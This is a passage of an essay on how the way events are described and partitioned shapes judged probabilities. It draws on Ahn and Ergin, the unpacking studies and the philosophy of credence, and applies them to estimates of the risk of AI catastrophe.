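In 2010 the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin developed a theory of how a person would choose if their beliefs depended on how events were described. It starts from the person's choices rather than their stated probabilities. Each description divides the future into a set of possibilities, called a partition, and the person has a separate set of preferences for each partition. The person follows the standard theory exactly within each partition, but their beliefs can differ from one partition to another.

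Every event E has a weight ν(E), and the probability the person acts on is

probability of E = ν(E) / (the sum of ν for every possibility in the partition)

This is support theory's formula extended to any number of possibilities. As with support, the weight of a whole needn't equal the total weight of its parts.

The manager of the theatre described earlier is considering insurance that pays £10,000 if the play closes early. If the policy mentions only "early closure", with a weight of 3 against 5 for the full run, the manager acts on a probability of 3/8 and, ignoring any dislike of risk, would pay up to £3,750. If the policy separately lists closure because of bad reviews (2), illness (2) and trouble with the building (1), it pays out in the same circumstances, but the manager acts on a probability of 5/10 and would pay up to £5,000. The manager has no new evidence, and each decision makes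 sense on its own.

Ahn and Ergin also use a person's choices to define what it means to overlook an event. An event is completely overlooked if the person ignores it unless someone mentions it, so that adding it to a wider category without mentioning it leaves the category's weight unchanged. An event is transparent if the person already had it in mind, so that the category's weight rises by the event's full weight. In the manager's case, illness would be transparent if "closure through reviews or illness" had a weight of 4, and completely overlooked if that category had a weight of 2, from the reviews alone.

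The distinction could be useful for AI scenarios. If engineered pandemics are transparent to someone, naming them separately shouldn't change what that person would pay for protection against AI catastrophe. If that person would pay more, they hadn't been fully counting pandemics. Their choices alone won't show whether they had forgotten the danger or never known of it. The model also doesn't specify which partition a person *should* use.

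### Which answer is better

Kahneman and Tversky (1982) explain that researchers show an error of judgment by comparing people's answers with an established fact or an accepted rule of logic or statistics. When people give an event a probability of 5% under one description and 12% under another, we can tell from the rule that at least one estimate is wrong, but we would need a fact to tell which. A reader who reviewed the literature for LessWrong asked whether to call the mistake an "unpacking fallacy" or a "failure to unpack fallacy", a question that the experiments on coherence can't answer.

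Actual figures are available for causes of death. The estimates for natural causes, 58% as a whole and 73% when the parts were judged separately and added up, came from a larger study in which Tversky and Koehler also asked about accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

| Cause of death | Judged as a whole | Sum of the parts | Actual share in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | More than 90% |
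| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | Less than 10% |

Adding up people's estimates for specific causes was more accurate than asking about the whole category for natural deaths, but less accurate for unnatural deaths. Estimates for the whole category were too low for natural deaths, which are common, and too high for unnatural deaths, which are rare, and adding up the parts raised both. If this carried over to AI, the better description would depend on whether people's ordinary estimates are too low or too high, which is what is in dispute.

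The unpacked answer isn't always better, either. In the theatre example, unpacking early closure raised the judged probability of early closure and unpacking the full run lowered it, and those changes can't both be improvements.

In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found a case where unpacking helped. People usually underestimate how long a task will take them, but those who first listed the steps of the task gave longer estimates, which reduced the bias. But these were estimates of time rather than probability, and the researchers knew beforehand which way people tend to err.

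Correcting the incoherence may work better than choosing a description. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues gave intelligence analysts a problem with a known correct answer, and found that unpacking affected their probabilities too. Adjusting each analyst's answers so that they added up properly, then averaging the results across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging alone reduces error, so the adjustment doesn't explain the whole improvement. The method also needs answers to several related questions, and most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe have answered only one.

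Even without knowing the outcome, a person has a reason to prefer the unpacked answer if the list reminded them of a realistic route they had forgotten. They can check this by asking whether they would have left that route out on purpose. If the list only made the route more vivid, they might do better to treat the difference between the two answers as a sign of how unsure they are.

### What a credence is a credence in

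A philosopher could deny that the two answers conflict, even though they concern the same event. David Chalmers argued in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011) that people have credences in something finer-grained than the state of the world a sentence describes. For example, Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, the first as the evening star and the second as the morning star. An ancient astronomer could be certain that Hesperus is Hesperus but doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If credences were simply about the planet and its properties, this astronomer would have two different credences in the same thing. Yet the astronomer isn't irrational, because only observation could have shown that both names refer to one planet.

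Replacing one name with another in a statement about someone's credence can make the statement false, even when both names refer to the same person or thing. Anna Mahtani's *The Objects of Credence* (2024) argues that this causes trouble for economists and ethicists who evaluate a policy by asking whether each person can expect to gain from it. For example, "the tallest person in the room" may expect to gain while "the oldest person in the room" expects to lose, even if they are the same person.

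These arguments don't excuse the effects of unpacking. Chalmers' own account depends on which possibilities reasoning alone leaves open. Reasoning alone shows that "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, so an ideal reasoner would have one credence for both, and giving them different numbers is still a mistake. To excuse the difference completely, a philosopher would have to treat each description as a separate object of credence. Then nobody could criticise a person who, asked about the roll of a die, gave "an even number" 50% and "a two, a four or a six" 70%.

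One could keep the fine objects and add a rule that a person who recognises two descriptions as equivalent should give them the same credence. That seems reasonable, and it makes the side-by-side question important in its own right. Someone who gives different answers to two questions about AI without noticing that they are equivalent has overlooked something, and once they notice, they have to change at least one answer.

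The philosophical choice makes only a limited difference to an ordinary reader of scenarios, because neither view determines which of their two answers to keep. If credences are about events, the two answers can't both report the reader's credence accurately. If credences are about something more fine-grained than events, the reader may really have had two credences, and should reconcile them once they see the connection.

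### Constructed numbers and prior beliefs

People sometimes argue that if a person made up a probability when asked for one, it reflects no earlier belief. Much of the psychology seems to encourage this view. In a passage reprinted in Book Excerptise's *Preference, Belief, and Similarity*, Tversky and Kahneman reject a "truth plus error" model, in which coherent beliefs lie beneath people's faulty answers. They disagree with the statistician Dennis Lindley, who said that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", and think the incoherence goes deeper than people's answers.

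Even the order in which people rank events can depend on the question. *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment* (Fox, 2000) found that people tend to judge both familiar events and their opposites likelier than unfamiliar ones. A New Yorker might say that rain tomorrow is likelier in New York than in Oslo, and then that a dry day is also likelier in New York, which contradicts the first judgment. More people also favored the familiar event when asked which event was likelier than when asked for each event's probability. Tversky similarly argued that equivalent ways of asking about preferences produce systematically different choices, which is hard to explain if people have a fixed ranking.

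But people can construct an answer on the spot from beliefs they already held. Someone asked how many windows their home has will probably have to picture each room and count. They had no number before the question, but their answer depends almost entirely on what they already believed about their home. The same is true of judged probabilities when people build them from things they know. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people typically work out a conditional probability by dividing the situation into cases, crossing out those that the new information excludes, and counting what is left. People can divide the situation poorly, and the wording affects how they divide it, but the cases come from their understanding of the situation. In the noise model, too, people construct every answer by counting, and their average answer still depends on a stable proportion in memory.

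Tversky and Kahneman's own comparison leaves room for an earlier belief behind the judged probability. They liken a set of beliefs about, for example, the political future of Central America to the view of Yosemite Valley from a lookout. A visitor's estimates of distances and angles won't obey the laws of geometry. In a triangle of landmarks, one angle may look larger than another even though the side opposite it looks shorter, which is impossible. The visitor has no accurate mental map behind these estimates. But the visitor saw the valley before anyone asked about angles, and the estimates depend on what the visitor saw.

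The inference is stronger when the answer depends heavily on something irrelevant and hardly at all on the person. The clearest case is the graduates whose median estimate of the probability of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million with a new answer format and a few examples. Even they may have already held a vaguer belief, such as that extinction is unlikely and not worth worrying about.

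A change in the average answer is also little evidence of how much each person's answer depends on an earlier belief. Four people might answer 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% to a packed question, and 4%, 8%, 23% and 63% to an unpacked one. The wording adds three percentage points to everyone's answer, so none of the eight answers is purely a report of an earlier belief. But the differences between the four people are far larger than the effect of the wording, and existed before anyone chose the wording. To measure how much earlier beliefs contribute, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions some time apart, but most of the AI studies gave each person only one wording.

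The sceptics and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration come closest to showing such differences. They discussed the same material and answered the same questions, but the sceptics still finished with a median of 0.12% and the worried participants with 20%. Because both groups saw the same wording, it can't explain a gap of more than 150 times. The groups must have differed beforehand, though not necessarily in a probability they already held. They could have had different general views about how often arguments for unprecedented events turn out to be right, and constructed a number from those views when asked.

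A stable estimate also doesn't show that the belief existed before the scenario. A researcher who has given the same figure for years may have formed it after reading a persuasive scenario and repeated it ever since, from memory and perhaps from a wish to be consistent. One could check whether the figure still reflects what the researcher believes by asking what would change it, and by how much. Someone who can name an experimental result that would halve their estimate has connected it to their other beliefs, however it first arose.
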